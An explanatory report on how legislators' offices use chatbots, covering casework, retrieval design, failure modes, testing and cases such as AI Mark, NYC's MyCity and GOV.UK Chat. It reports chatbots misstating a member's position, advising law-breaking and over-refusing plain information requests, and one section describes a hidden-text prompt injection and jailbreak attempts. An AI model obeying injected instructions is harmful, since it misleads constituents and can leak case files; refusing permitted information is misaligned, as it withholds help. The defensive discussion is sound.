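# Chatbots in political offices: answering constituents and solving problems versus making decisions

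## What does a legislator's office do, and where could a chatbot fit?

A chatbot is a program that answers in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, legislators and their staff have used chatbots for much of their offices' daily work: replying to the public, helping people who are stuck with a public agency, reading up on issues, and drafting letters, speeches and laws. A few governments have also given an AI system a political title. The dispute over these uses is partly about how well chatbots do the work and partly about who holds authority. A politician who signs or acts on what a chatbot produced may still be making the decision, or may have stopped doing so without anyone noticing.

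How much either worry matters depends on the task, and a legislator's office does much more than prepare its member to speak and vote.

### The work and who does it

Most of the office's work begins with a constituent, a person who lives in the area the member represents. In Roll Call's *‘Overwhelmed and underwater’* (2025), Anne Meeker, a former US House caseworker now at the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, divides calls to congressional offices into those from people voicing an opinion and those from people asking for help. Offices also get simple enquiries, such as how to book a tour of the Capitol. An intern often answers the phone, as Representative Norma Torres of California points out in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), the record of a December 2025 hearing.

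*Casework in a Congressional Office* (Petersen, 2012) defines casework as the response or service that members of Congress give to constituents who ask for assistance. A typical case is a late pension payment or a stalled visa application. The caseworker gets the constituent's permission to see the file, writes to the agency, follows up, and explains the reply. According to the guide's 2021 edition, published by the Congressional Research Service, staff can ask an agency to consider a case and sometimes argue for a favourable outcome, but they cannot force it to hurry or to rule for the constituent.

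A good caseworker knows whom to call and how each agency's process works. Offices lose that knowledge when the caseworker leaves, as Meeker (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony Related to Strengthening Congressional Casework*, and new offices start from scratch. Constituents can have a lot at stake. Torres said that her office had returned over $23 million to constituents by August 2025, and that some of its open cases were ten years old.

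Opinions and questions about policy go to different staff. In a House office, a legislative correspondent usually drafts the replies, often as a form letter when hundreds of people have sent the same campaign email. *Casework Crisis*, an article by Lilly, a researcher at the Institute for Government, a London think tank, reports that such mail fills more of a British MP's inbox than casework does, though casework usually takes more effort. One MP in the article, Lizzi Collinge, finds that writing individual replies helps her think through an issue. So some of the time a drafting tool saves is time a member would have spent forming a view.

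Legislative assistants read bills, prepare briefings and recommend positions. Staff may recommend how the member should vote, but they cannot cast the vote. Legislative assistants or the press secretary write speeches. Ward (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, told the December hearing on behalf of the House Digital Service that the House has given offices access to AI tools that can also help with speeches. The member and staff decide what a bill or amendment should do, and specialist drafters usually help turn that into legal text.

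The member is responsible for all of this, including work they never see. A British MP is the legal employer of the office's staff and decides how to organise the work, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*. American offices also have wide discretion over what counts as casework and how to handle it, the Congressional Research Service (2021) notes in an overview of constituent services.

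Politicians have long put their names to other people's words. In Britain, civil servants draft letters that ministers sign. The Cabinet Office's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2025* (2026) separately lists 737 letters on tax policy, which the tax authority drafts and Treasury ministers sign. So the fact that a member didn't write a letter is no objection to using a chatbot. It matters more what the member loses by replacing a human drafter, whom the member can ask where a sentence came from and can dismiss for making things up.

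### How much of it there is

Offices want help because they get more mail than their staff can handle, although it is hard to establish how much more. In Britain, the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA) has no systematic data on casework across the 650 MPs' offices it funds. Its chief executive told the Speaker's Committee for IPSA that the authority had been asking for figures on email "for quite some time" and still didn't have them (*IPSA’s Main Estimate and Business Plan 2026-27*, 2026).

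The parliamentary estate received 828,242 items of post in 2025, about a quarter of them for the House of Lords, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary Estate* (2026). That leaves an average of at most about 18 items a week for each MP. The Labour MP Terry Jermy, writing in The House's *MPs need more expert caseworkers to meet rising demands*, says that MPs received an average of 12 to 15 letters a week in the 1950s and 1960s, and that most now get well over 200 emails a day. If he is roughly right, nearly all of the growth is in email. But a staffer whom Lilly interviewed put her office's traffic at around 2,000 emails a month, less than half of Jermy's rate.

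Counts of casework vary even more. Several MPs posted totals for 2025 on social media, and those that Lilly collected range from 6,825 cases to 11,000. These MPs must be using "case" broadly. In the same year, the Cabinet Office counted 181,927 pieces of correspondence from MPs and peers to government departments and agencies, an average of at most 280 per MP. Most of the cases, then, either went to councils, hospitals and companies or ended with a reply from the MP's office. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, gives a lower count of 150 new cases a month, up from 40 when he entered Parliament in 2017.

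The Cabinet Office total was 31% higher than in 2024. That probably overstates the trend, because a general election interrupted MPs' work in 2024, and Watts (2026), in *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose*, gives a higher total of 206,515 for 2023. Departments and agencies answered 71% of the letters within the target of 20 working days, but the Department for Work and Pensions, which handles benefits, answered only 36% in that time. A chatbot can shorten the time it takes to write to that department, but not the wait for a reply. Watts warns that the volume of letters could rise further if drafting becomes almost effortless.

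IPSA's chair told the Speaker's Committee for IPSA that the budget for MPs' staff had also grown, from £103 million in 2019 to £184 million. The budget is based on five full-time staff per office, although some MPs spread it over ten or more people. Some MPs have asked for one more person in every office, while others told IPSA that current numbers are adequate. Jermy wants specialist caseworkers instead of AI. He employs one for special educational needs, who supports families through tribunal hearings, where drafting software can't replace a person.

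American limits on staff are older and tighter. The House has limited each member to 18 permanent full-time staff since 1975 and has allowed up to four more, who may work part time, since 1979, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). The average member represented about 761,000 people in 2020, The Fulcrum reports. Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told the December hearing that Congress receives more than 81 million calls a year, though this is not an official count. That would average about 150,000 calls for each of the 541 offices in both chambers.

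Averages also hide surges. In February 2025 the Senate was receiving 1,600 calls a minute instead of the usual 40, Senator Lisa Murkowski said in Roll Call. House staffing began to fall again that year, and offices have been hiring more interns while permanent entry-level posts decline, according to Nehls's analysis of House spending records in *When Interns Become Infrastructure*. By December 2025, 150 House offices had licences for Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot the House had approved, and the rest were due to get access in January.

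### What a chatbot is, and why it makes things up

The chatbots that offices use run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question, the model calculates which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Its developers have also trained it on examples of good answers, so that it answers a question instead of, say, listing similar ones. The chatbot is the program that passes the question to the model and shows the answer. It may also give the model documents or web search results.

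A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Williamson explains in *AI in parliaments* that hallucinations often happen where the system lacks accurate knowledge or context. Suppose a constituent asks how long she has to appeal against the refusal of a disability benefit. Writing about appeals contains many deadlines (30 days, 60 days, one month), and the model produces one that fits the sentence. The deadline is probably right if the model's training text covered this benefit well. Otherwise, the model is still likely to give a number in the same assured tone, because it produces likely text without checking it against the rules. The constituent can't tell from the wording whether the deadline is right. Giving the model the correct rule along with the question makes an error less likely, but the model can still misstate the rule.

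An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. When asked about a delayed passport, a chatbot drafts a letter to the passport agency and leaves it on the screen. An agent could also send the letter, record it in the case file and close the case. Both may use the same model, but the agent can send a letter containing a mistake before anyone has read it.

### Helping and deciding

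Four terms mark the boundary between help and decision.

Assistance is work that informs or prepares a decision that a person then makes using their own judgement. For example, a chatbot can summarise a long committee report for a legislative assistant, who reads the summary, checks the disputed passages against the original and advises the member.

An office delegates a decision when it lets a system settle the matter, either formally or because nobody reconsiders the output. If a program files some messages under "no reply needed" and no one opens that folder, the office has delegated the choice of whom to ignore, even if its written policy assigns that choice to staff.

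The final decision-maker is the person who has the authority, information and time to decide otherwise, and who answers for the result. A member fits this description if they get a draft reply about a hospital closure in the morning, with the constituent's letter attached, and can throw the draft away. The same member doesn't fit it when given 300 letters to sign between two votes, because they no longer have time to use their authority to reject a draft.

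Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to those it affects and to bear the consequences. Even if a chatbot made the error, a legislator whose office wrongly tells a constituent that she has no right of appeal owes her an explanation and a remedy, and may lose her vote.

The table applies these distinctions to the office's tasks. A task settles something if finishing it closes a question for somebody and the question stays closed unless a person reopens it.

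| Task | Who is affected | Can an error be undone? | Does the task settle anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General enquiries | The person asking | Usually, with a correction, unless the person has already acted on the answer | No |
| Sorting mail and cases | Everyone waiting for a reply | Partly: staff can move a message up, but the lost time is gone | Yes: who gets attention first |
| Casework: advice and letters to agencies | The constituent, often a whole family | Sometimes; a missed deadline or a leaked record may be beyond repair | Not the claim itself, which the agency decides |
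| Casework: taking up or closing a case | The constituent | Yes, if the constituent comes back | Yes: whether the office helps |
| Letters on policy | The recipient, and the member whose position the letter states | Partly: a correction can follow, but the first letter may circulate | It commits the member to a position |
| Research and briefings | The member, and anyone whom the member's decision touches | Yes, until someone acts on it | No, though it can narrow the options |
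| Speeches | The audience and the member | Partly: the member can correct the record | It commits the member, without legal effect |
| Drafting bills and amendments | Everyone the law would cover | Easily before passage; afterwards it usually takes another law | Not until the legislature adopts the text |
| Voting | Everyone the law would cover | Rarely | Yes |

Nearly every task in a legislator's office other than voting consists of writing or labelling text, so a chatbot can attempt almost any of them. Staff can use it and read its output before anyone else does, or the public can use it directly.

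Sorting deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it can decide what happens to a constituent. Noveck advised Congress to use AI "to sort and to organize and not to make decisions". Her main example was public questions for committee hearings, where putting one question in the wrong group does little harm. Mistakes in sorting an office's inbox can do more. Marie Goldman, a Liberal Democrat MP, told the Speaker's Committee for IPSA that all her constituents get a reply, but how quickly depends on how her office has triaged them. If a program files a letter about an eviction next week among the campaign emails, and nobody looks there until the week after, the office will read it after the eviction date.

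## How is a chatbot built on an office's own knowledge?

A language model's training data probably doesn't include the member's last letter about the hospital, or the name of the person at the council who actually gets repairs done. The office keeps most of this knowledge, including positions, speeches, past replies, local contacts, procedures and case notes, in its own files. A chatbot usually answers from those files through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question.

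### Instructions, retrieval and fine-tuning

Some people who say they have "trained" a chatbot on their files have only written instructions, which the program sends to the model with every question. These might tell it to use plain English, rely on the passages supplied and give no legal advice. Instructions work well for setting tone, format and limits, and staff can change them quickly, but they are a poor place to keep hundreds of files. The Italian Chamber of Deputies advises its members to specify the task, the readers, the documents to use, the format and the constraints, according to Open's *Il vademecum per i deputati su come usare l'Ai* (2026).

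Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples the office chooses, which changes the numbers inside the model. It suits a skill or style that changes little. *L’era dell’intelligenza artificiale* (Senato della Repubblica, 2026) describes how the Chamber periodically fine-tunes the speech recognition software behind its transcripts. An MP's office could fine-tune a model on a thousand of the member's letters to get drafts that sound like the member.

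Retrieval suits material that changes, such as the council's repair deadline, better than training does. When the deadline changes, staff replace the document, and the next answer can draw on the new one and link to it. If the model had been trained on the old deadline, that figure would remain somewhere in the model's parameters, and staff couldn't find and delete it as they would a file.

Official records can confuse training with retrieval. *Ask Ops Chatbot*, a record from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, documents a December 2024 prototype that answers civil servants' questions about leave, travel and other staff rules. It describes 1,101 intranet files as material for "training the model", but the developers had built a retrieval system and, as the record also explains, couldn't fine-tune the model. An office can also combine the methods, as the Italian Chamber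 has done, according to IlSoftware.it's *L'IA entra in Parlamento con Norma, MSE e Depuchat*.

### From the constituent's words to a cited answer

Suppose a council tenant writes to her MP: "The wall in my son's room has gone black again. I've rung the council four times since March and nobody comes. What can I do?" (The tenant, the council and its rules are invented.)

Staff first have to choose the documents the chatbot will use. The collection should include the current guide to housing repairs, not last year's, along with the council's complaints procedure and a list of contacts. Each document needs a date, an owner and a note of who may see it. An office that offers a chatbot to the public, as the British MP Mark Sewards did with "AI Mark", should include only documents it would be willing to publish.

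The program then splits the documents into passages, because the one rule that the tenant needs would be hard to find in a whole manual. A cut in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes how the assistant on the official website of Tlaxcala, a Mexican state, avoids this by keeping each of the state's 1,143 procedures whole, with fields for the cost, the deadline and the responsible office.

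The next step is to build an index. A small model converts each passage into a long list of numbers (1,024 in Tlaxcala), so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the tenant's question in the same way and looks for the passages with the closest lists. "Gone black" and "damp and mould" should get similar lists even though they share no words. Ordinary keyword search is better at finding exact names and form numbers.

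Tlaxcala's assistant uses both kinds of search. A record gets 1/(60 + its rank) from each search, and the program adds the two scores. On ranks alone, if the repairs guide came first by meaning and twelfth by keywords, it would score 1/61 + 1/72, or 0.0303. A record that came fifth in both searches would score 0.0308 and rank above it. The program also adds bonuses, which can outweigh the ranks. A match with the record's title can earn up to 0.25, while the two ranks together give at most 0.033. Another model then compares the question with each leading candidate and reorders the candidates.

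The program now sends the model its instructions, the best few passages and the tenant's question. For Ask Ops, the developers gave the model a role and a format, explained which office's guidance prevails, and told it to return "No answer found" if the documents didn't contain an answer. They also lowered the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

The top passage might read, "Damp and mould: the council inspects within 10 working days of a report. If it misses this date, the tenant may make a formal complaint, quoting the repair reference." The chatbot might then draft this reply: "The council should have inspected within 10 working days of your first report. You can now make a formal complaint, and should quote your repair reference." A link under the draft leads to the relevant section of the guide, so a caseworker can check the wording before the reply goes out.

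The tenant may not have a reference number, and the passage doesn't cover that. After four unsuccessful calls, the problem also needs a caseworker, so the program should hand it over with the draft attached. In Tlaxcala, the assistant can answer, ask a clarifying question or decline. It often has to decline, since about one in eight live questions concerned a service that the state doesn't run. Clarifying questions also have a drawback, since 53% of people who got a menu of options dropped out at that point.

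Finally, the program logs the question, the passages, the answer and any changes staff made. Without the log, nobody can tell whether a wrong answer came from the search, the document or the model. The log also holds constituents' private details, so the office has to protect it like any other case file.

### How it goes wrong

The search may miss the right passage. In Tlaxcala, it ranked the right record first for 91.5% of 130 test questions. This fell to 85.4% when Cruz Degante added the state's phone directory to the same index, because short directory entries outranked procedures. Letters to an MP are full of personal details, which can also skew the results. For example, "I am a woman and I want to register my trademark" tended to bring up welfare programmes.

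A relevant passage may be out of date. Suppose the member gave a speech opposing a licensing scheme for landlords in 2022, then one supporting it in 2025. Both speeches match a question about licensing equally well, so the chatbot may quote the old one as her current view. The campaign chatbot of Fratelli d'Italia, the Italian prime minister's party, gave outdated facts. Open's *Fratelli d’Italia lancia il chatbot elettorale* (2026) reports that it still listed Roberto Vannacci as deputy secretary of the League party, and ranked the government as the third longest-lived in the republic's history when it had already become the longest. Dating each document helps only if someone is responsible for removing the old ones.

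Two current documents can also conflict. If the office's guide gives 10 working days for an inspection and a council leaflet gives 15, the chatbot may give either figure. The Ask Ops developers wrote instructions for handling conflicting guidance, and an MP's office can do the same for council rules. Such instructions won't work when the MP has voted one way and spoken another. In that case, the chatbot should show staff both passages and leave the reply to them.

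An answer that goes slightly beyond its source is harder to spot. The guide promises an *inspection* within 10 working days, but the draft promises a *repair* in that time and links to the right section. Tlaxcala's assistant checks that every fee or validity period in a generated answer also appears in the official record. A similar check on deadlines would catch an invented "14 days" but miss this mistake, because the number 10 is in the guide. The state avoids most of the risk by answering 89% of questions with filled-in fixed templates, with no free writing by the model. Auditors checked 40 answers that the model did write and found no invented fees, though with so few answers the true rate could be as high as 8.8%.

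An answer can mislead even when every fact in it is right. The Italian Chamber's guidance warns deputies that a summary may leave out relevant positions or subtly give some interpretations more authority. Answers drawn from parliamentary debates are especially prone to this, because the members who speak most often can dominate the results. Avvenire's *La Bicocca ha lanciato un sito per navigare (facilmente) i lavori parlamentari* (2026) describes a university prototype, ParliamentRAG, that tries to correct this by picking the most authoritative speaker on the topic from each parliamentary group.

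Case notes are dangerous because retrieval looks for text similar to the question. The best match for the tenant's question may be last year's note on her neighbour's mould, which also mentions his asthma and rent arrears. Telling the model to leave personal details out of its answer is weak protection, because it has already received the note. It's safer to keep case notes in a separate index and have the program check what the user may see before it searches. According to Open, Fratelli d'Italia's public chatbot draws on confidential dossiers that the party sends to its members of parliament. A question from anyone could therefore, in principle, bring out a passage meant only for them.

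A hostile document can contain instructions to the chatbot. Someone might email the office a "briefing" that includes, in white text on a white page, an order to tell constituents that the member supports a new bypass. The model receives the office's instructions and the retrieved passages as one run of text and has no reliable way to separate them, so it may follow the order. If the chatbot only drafts replies, staff have a chance to catch the false sentence, but a similar order might cause an agent with access to the mailbox to forward case files. Offices can limit the damage by keeping outsiders' mail out of the trusted index and by not letting the chatbot send anything.

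### How errors compound

In an invented example, an office's search finds the right passage for 92% of questions, and when it does, the model answers correctly 95% of the time. Since 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874, about 87% of questions get a correct answer based on the right passage.

Out of 1,000 questions, the model answers 874 correctly from the correct passage and 46 incorrectly despite having it. The other 80 reach the model without the correct passage. It may guess some of those correctly from its general training, but its citation won't support the answer. The number of constituents who get a wrong answer is 46 if the chatbot refuses to answer all 80, and up to 126 if it never refuses.

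A better model doesn't fix the search, so even a model that never erred would leave this office at 92%. The chatbot does worse on questions that need two passages. If the search has a 92% chance of finding each passage, and the chances are independent, it finds both about 85% of the time, and the final figure falls to about 80%.

### Testing a chatbot on past questions

An office can measure its own rates with questions from its inbox. Staff might pick 200, remove the names, and record the passage that answers each one and the reply an experienced caseworker would give today, since older replies may be out of date. The set should include questions the chatbot ought to refuse or hand over, and topics on which the member has changed position. Staff can also plant a few documents containing hidden instructions to test whether the chatbot obeys them. They have to remove the original replies from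 the index so that the chatbot can't copy them.

Staff should then score the search separately from the answer. If the search found the right passage and the answer is still wrong, the fault is in the instructions or the model, and reorganising the documents won't help. They check that each answer is correct and that the cited passage supports it. They count refusals separately, both those that were proper and those where the documents did contain an answer. They should also look at which errors occurred, since one wrong appeal deadline can do more harm than ten wrong opening hours.

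With only 200 questions, a score of 87% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Staff should also hold back some questions until they have finished adjusting the system. In Tlaxcala, rules written for the state's own portal raised accuracy from 77.5% to 86.5% on a set of 200 questions, and Cruz Degante warns that the rules may fit those questions too closely. The office needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a large part of the documents.

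### What studies have measured

The 86.5% from Tlaxcala is the best result here for a system in public use, though the man who reports it also built the system. When he accounts for people who gave up at a clarifying menu, the assistant resolves only 71% of questions.

A Greek system did worse, with 66.6% accuracy on 500 questions about official decisions, according to *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025). Another model wrote the questions, and software scored the answers. The system searched by keyword alone and used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old, so a current build would probably do better. On 20 harder questions that required combining decisions, it got 14 fully right and three partly right. The paper reports this as 85%, but its own formula, which gives half credit for a partly right answer, yields 77.5%. The system was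 weakest at adding up sums of money.

*AI-Voyager* (2026) tested the search step alone, using 776 questions about legal documents, specifically contracts and privacy policies. When the search retrieved two passages per question, it found 77.3% of the relevant material on average. With four passages it found 90.9%, but the share of retrieved text that was relevant fell from 62.0% to 37.5%. An office that retrieves more passages misses fewer rules but gives the model more irrelevant text to misuse.

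Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, tested ten models from late 2025 and early 2026, all with web search, on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Australia, Canada and the United States. The best model scored 78.3%, while five volunteers with a search engine averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions. In 72.1% of the errors, the model either hadn't searched or hadn't found the right page. In most of the others, it had found the page but still answered wrongly. Average accuracy was 65.6% on federal questions and 56.7% on local ones, which matters for offices that handle local problems such as housing repairs.

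An office's closed collection is easier to search than the open web, so these scores don't apply directly. Still, a single round of retrieval added less than one percentage point to the models' no-search scores, while letting them search repeatedly added ten. A chatbot that can reword "gone black" and search again may be worth the extra wait.

### What parliaments have planned and built

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, collects designs for such systems. Its *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025) defines a use case as a description of how a system should work, so an entry doesn't show that anyone built the system. According to the collection's web page of the same name, parliaments had approved or tried out some of the designs, while others were only ideas.

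IPU's *AI-powered parliamentary bill and document chatbot for enhanced legislative analysis* (2024) describes Bahrain's plan for a chatbot that would answer questions from members and staff about bills and amendments. The system would control access and log every exchange. Sensibly, it would also flag missing or outdated documents and give contact details for the team responsible.

IPU's *AI-powered customer support chatbot* (2024) describes a plan, contributed by the European Parliament, for a help desk chatbot that would pass anything it couldn't resolve to a person and record the conversation in the support team's ticket system. IPU's *Chatbot on security in the European Parliament* (2024) covers S.A.S.H.A., which answers staff questions about security, points to the relevant intranet page and gives a phone number after too many questions it can't handle. That entry names a hosting company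 and reads partly like an account of an existing system, but it doesn't make clear whether staff use it today. Davies's *An AI tool is making the European Parliament’s history easier to understand* (2024) reports that the Parliament launched Archibot, a public chatbot for its historical archives, in October 2024 with technology from the AI company Anthropic.

Italy has made the most progress from planning a chatbot to using one. In May 2024 its Chamber of Deputies submitted IPU's *Chatbot for the parliamentary documentation website* (2024), a design for a chatbot that would link to the sources for its answers. The chatbot in a companion plan, IPU's *Chatbot for a better understanding of the process of a bill* (2024), would draw on six databases, including those for amendments, hearings and votes. Both chatbots would apologise and ask the user to rephrase when they failed.

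The Chamber then developed three tools from a separate call for proposals. According to the Senato della Repubblica dossier, one of them, for writing amendments, was in production by January 2026 and deputies were using it. The tool includes a chatbot that answers only from the Chamber's research dossiers and witnesses' written evidence, with a link for every statement. Adnkronos' *Manovra 2027, quasi 7mila emendamenti*, on the latest budget bill, still calls the tool a prototype.

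The dossier doesn't list the other two, Norma and DepuChat, as in production. Norma answers questions about legislative statistics. DepuChat is meant to tell the public what deputies have done, politely decline other topics, and resist attempts to manipulate it. All three tools draw on documents that are already public. An MP's office has a harder job, because much of its most useful knowledge is in private case notes.

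## Can a chatbot answer constituents directly?

In August 2025 Mark Sewards, the Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley, released AI Mark, a web chatbot that anyone could talk to and that answered in an imitation of his voice. Nobody in his office saw its answers before callers heard them. Governments also run public chatbots, which explain rules and services without imitating a politician. Comparing these with AI Mark helps show which of its problems came from being a chatbot and which came from imitating Sewards.

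### AI Mark

Miller reports in *Mark Sewards, a British politician made an AI clone of himself* that Sewards received more than 6,000 messages in his first three months in Parliament and couldn't answer them all himself. Jeremy Smith, the head of Neural Voice, a start-up in the constituency, suggested a chatbot and built it for free. Sewards writes in his later account, *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology*, that it was meant to be "a clever voicemail" that answered casework and policy questions while the office was closed. He also wanted to help a local business, which PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP* gives as his main reason.

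Software turned the caller's spoken question into text. GPT-4o mini, the small OpenAI model that the Greek researchers also used, wrote a reply. A synthesiser read it aloud in Sewards's voice, which Smith had recorded for about two hours. Sewards had supplied his stances, his speeches and typical solutions to casework problems. The launch statement in West Leeds Dispatch's *MP Mark Sewards launches AI version of himself* also lists his social media profiles and past correspondence with constituents as sources. His office received a recording of each conversation.

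Sewards tested the chatbot extensively, then gave it to journalists first because he expected them to try to break it. During an hour of questions from PoliticsHome, it declined to write a speech for Parliament or to insult other politicians. But it wrote a dating profile for Sewards, who is married with children, and made up a drag name for him. He promised to tighten the chatbot's restrictions.

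Two of its political answers were more serious. Asked about the Iraq war, the chatbot replied that Tony Blair's decision to join had divided the Labour Party and damaged public trust. Sewards had never spoken publicly about Iraq, and he explained that the chatbot was drawing on his policy positions and other responses he had given it. When a reporter from the newspaper Metro asked about cuts to Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, the chatbot answered that Sewards opposed them, although, as Raconteur points out, he had voted for them. The dating profile was obviously a joke, but constituents could not tell from the Universal Credit answer that it was false.

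Most of the traffic came from social media. Some people spent hours trying to make the chatbot misbehave, and one person from Ukraine held long conversations with it, hoping it would endorse a repressive regime. Some constituents also used it and got answers about potholes, streetlights and housing. Sewards doesn't say how many did or how many of the answers were right, so it's hard to know how well AI Mark served them.

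Sewards's main finding was that AI Mark needed loose guardrails (limits on what a chatbot may discuss, say or do) to hold a useful conversation, but loosening them even slightly raised the risk of more dating profiles. After thousands of conversations, he had tightened them so far that the chatbot responded only to key phrases. Guardrails are hard to set partly because proper and improper requests can look alike. A rule against relationship advice blocks the dating profile, but it also blocks a woman who asks for help because her partner has taken her bank card. A stronger model than GPT-4o mini would probably tell these two requests apart more often.

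AI Mark didn't save any time either, because Sewards read every transcript to avoid missing a constituent's question or request for help. An office could reduce the reading by asking callers for a postcode, since many of AI Mark's callers had probably never lived in Leeds.

### What the critics objected to

In BBC News' *MP becomes first to create himself as an AI bot*, Susan Oman, who studies data and AI at the University of Sheffield, warns that an MP who tries to be more available through a chatbot may leave constituents feeling less listened to. She adds that some people, especially older ones, don't realise they are talking to a chatbot and can find the experience distressing. The MP's bot, AI Mark, introduced itself as both an AI and the MP, with the greeting "Hi, I'm AI Mark Sewards, Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley".

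Victoria Honeyman, a professor of politics at the University of Leeds, told the BBC that most people would be fairly comfortable with a chatbot that answered simple messages, and that this could free the MP for complicated cases. She worried that people with painful problems might be upset to be put through to a chatbot, even briefly.

Samuel Jackson, a Liberal Democrat who stood for Parliament in 2024, objects in Lib Dem Voice's *AI Chatbots should not play a role in our parliamentary democracy* that an office could use a chatbot to avoid concerns the MP or the party would rather not address. He argues that people who email an MP may get a standard reply, but they can expect that a person has considered what they wrote. He also objects to exposing information about housing, health and immigration status. This objection applies to AI Mark in particular, because Neural Voice's privacy policy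 allowed the company to keep personal information for as long as it thought necessary, according to PC Gamer. An office shouldn't take casework on those terms, however good the chatbot's answers are.

The day after the launch, YouGov (2025) asked 7,351 British adults whether they would rather contact their MP through an AI chatbot of the MP or by existing methods. Only 10% preferred the chatbot. But the question made people choose between the two, while Sewards offered the chatbot in addition to phone and email. People who prefer email might still try a chatbot late at night.

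Sewards replied that AI Mark was a prototype he would adjust as needed, and that he could only learn about the technology by trying it. He compared it to the arrival of email, which MPs also had to get used to. His best answer to Jackson is that he read the transcripts, so people who used AI Mark did eventually reach their MP. But an office that adopted a chatbot to reduce its workload would be under constant pressure to stop reading them.

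### Chatbots that explain rules and services

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with city regulations. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI system and used information from the city's Department of Small Business Services. Five months later, The Markup (2024), a technology news site, found that it was telling businesses to break the law. It told landlords they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers, and it misstated the minimum wage. It also said a shop could refuse cash, although the city had banned this practice in 2020.

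When asked whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, New York City's chatbot correctly described the rules on *reporting* tips but then wrongly concluded that the employer could keep some of them, according to Futurism's *Mamdani Is Shutting Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*. The official text it used was real, but it covered a related subject and didn't support that conclusion. A link to the source would have taken the employer to a real city page about tips, and a quick look at it might even have reassured them that the answer was right.

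Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city had built it to give business owners legal information. It now added a warning not to use the chatbot's answers "as legal or professional advice", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The New York City Comptroller's later *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the chatbot still appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars, and ended it, VICE reports.

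GOV.UK Chat is the best evidence that a public chatbot can do better. The Government Digital Service, the British government's digital unit, built it to answer questions using only the guidance on the government's website. The unit describes two pilots in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the government's phone app. Experts and software scored samples of the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, helped by better models. The latest version uses Anthropic's Claude.

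GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure refers only to the answers it gives, then out of 1,000 such questions it answers 792 accurately, gets 88 wrong or partly wrong, and leaves 120 unanswered. The developers say that many of the inaccurate answers cover only part of the question. In a survey, 73% of users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but these figures are less certain because they seem to come from just 45 responses, which would put a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on the first.

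The Government Digital Service evaluated its own chatbot, so outside tests matter. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes how LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes, tried common tax questions on it in May 2026. The chatbot dealt well with a question about £5,000 of bank interest. When asked about giving a house to a sister, it said no capital gains tax would arise, though the tax can apply to such gifts. LITRG also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay the winter heating payment, and the chatbot began its answer with a confident no. Repayment depends on total income, with a threshold of £35,000, so that person would have to repay if they also earned £3,000 from a part-time job. A caseworker would have asked whether the pension was the person's only income. LITRG found lower accuracy than the official 90%, though on a much smaller set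 of questions that covered only tax.

The service opened quietly to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. Hargrove (2026) writes in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* that by then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, and that it was performing as well as in the latest pilot. Government Digital Service's official app page, *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), still listed the service after an August update. It works only in the app, and some Android users who navigate with a keyboard can't select individual links in its answers, according to Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*. This is a serious defect because the service relies on people following those links to check its answers.

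Ministers hope GOV.UK Chat will shorten phone queues. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* cites research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. This is an estimate, and a fall in calls would be much better evidence. Measurements show that GOV.UK Chat succeeds at answering questions, but it is not yet clear whether it saves staff time.

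### How much should the chatbot refuse?

GOV.UK Chat also has to trade usefulness against safety, but its position is easier than AI Mark's because its developers can limit it to published guidance, which covers much of what people want to know. During the pilots, users made 508 attempts to "jailbreak" it, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply. That is roughly one for every 50 questions, and the Government Digital Service reports that the guardrails stopped them all. AI Mark's users were more mischievous, probably because people enjoy making a politician's chatbot misbehave more than one that explains driving licences.

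Restrictions on what a chatbot can say lead it to refuse some questions. *Government launches AI chatbot*, an article by the consumer group Which?, describes one of its writers asking GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer, even when she reworded the question. The rule against giving advice is sensible, since the right choice depends on someone's circumstances. But the rule seems to have also stopped the chatbot from listing the reliefs open to everyone, which would be information rather than advice.

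Asking the user for more detail can ease the problem. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question, so the developers let the chatbot ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. That keeps the limit where it was and helps more people on the right side of it. (The Tlaxcala results are a reminder that people give up when the clarification is a long menu.)

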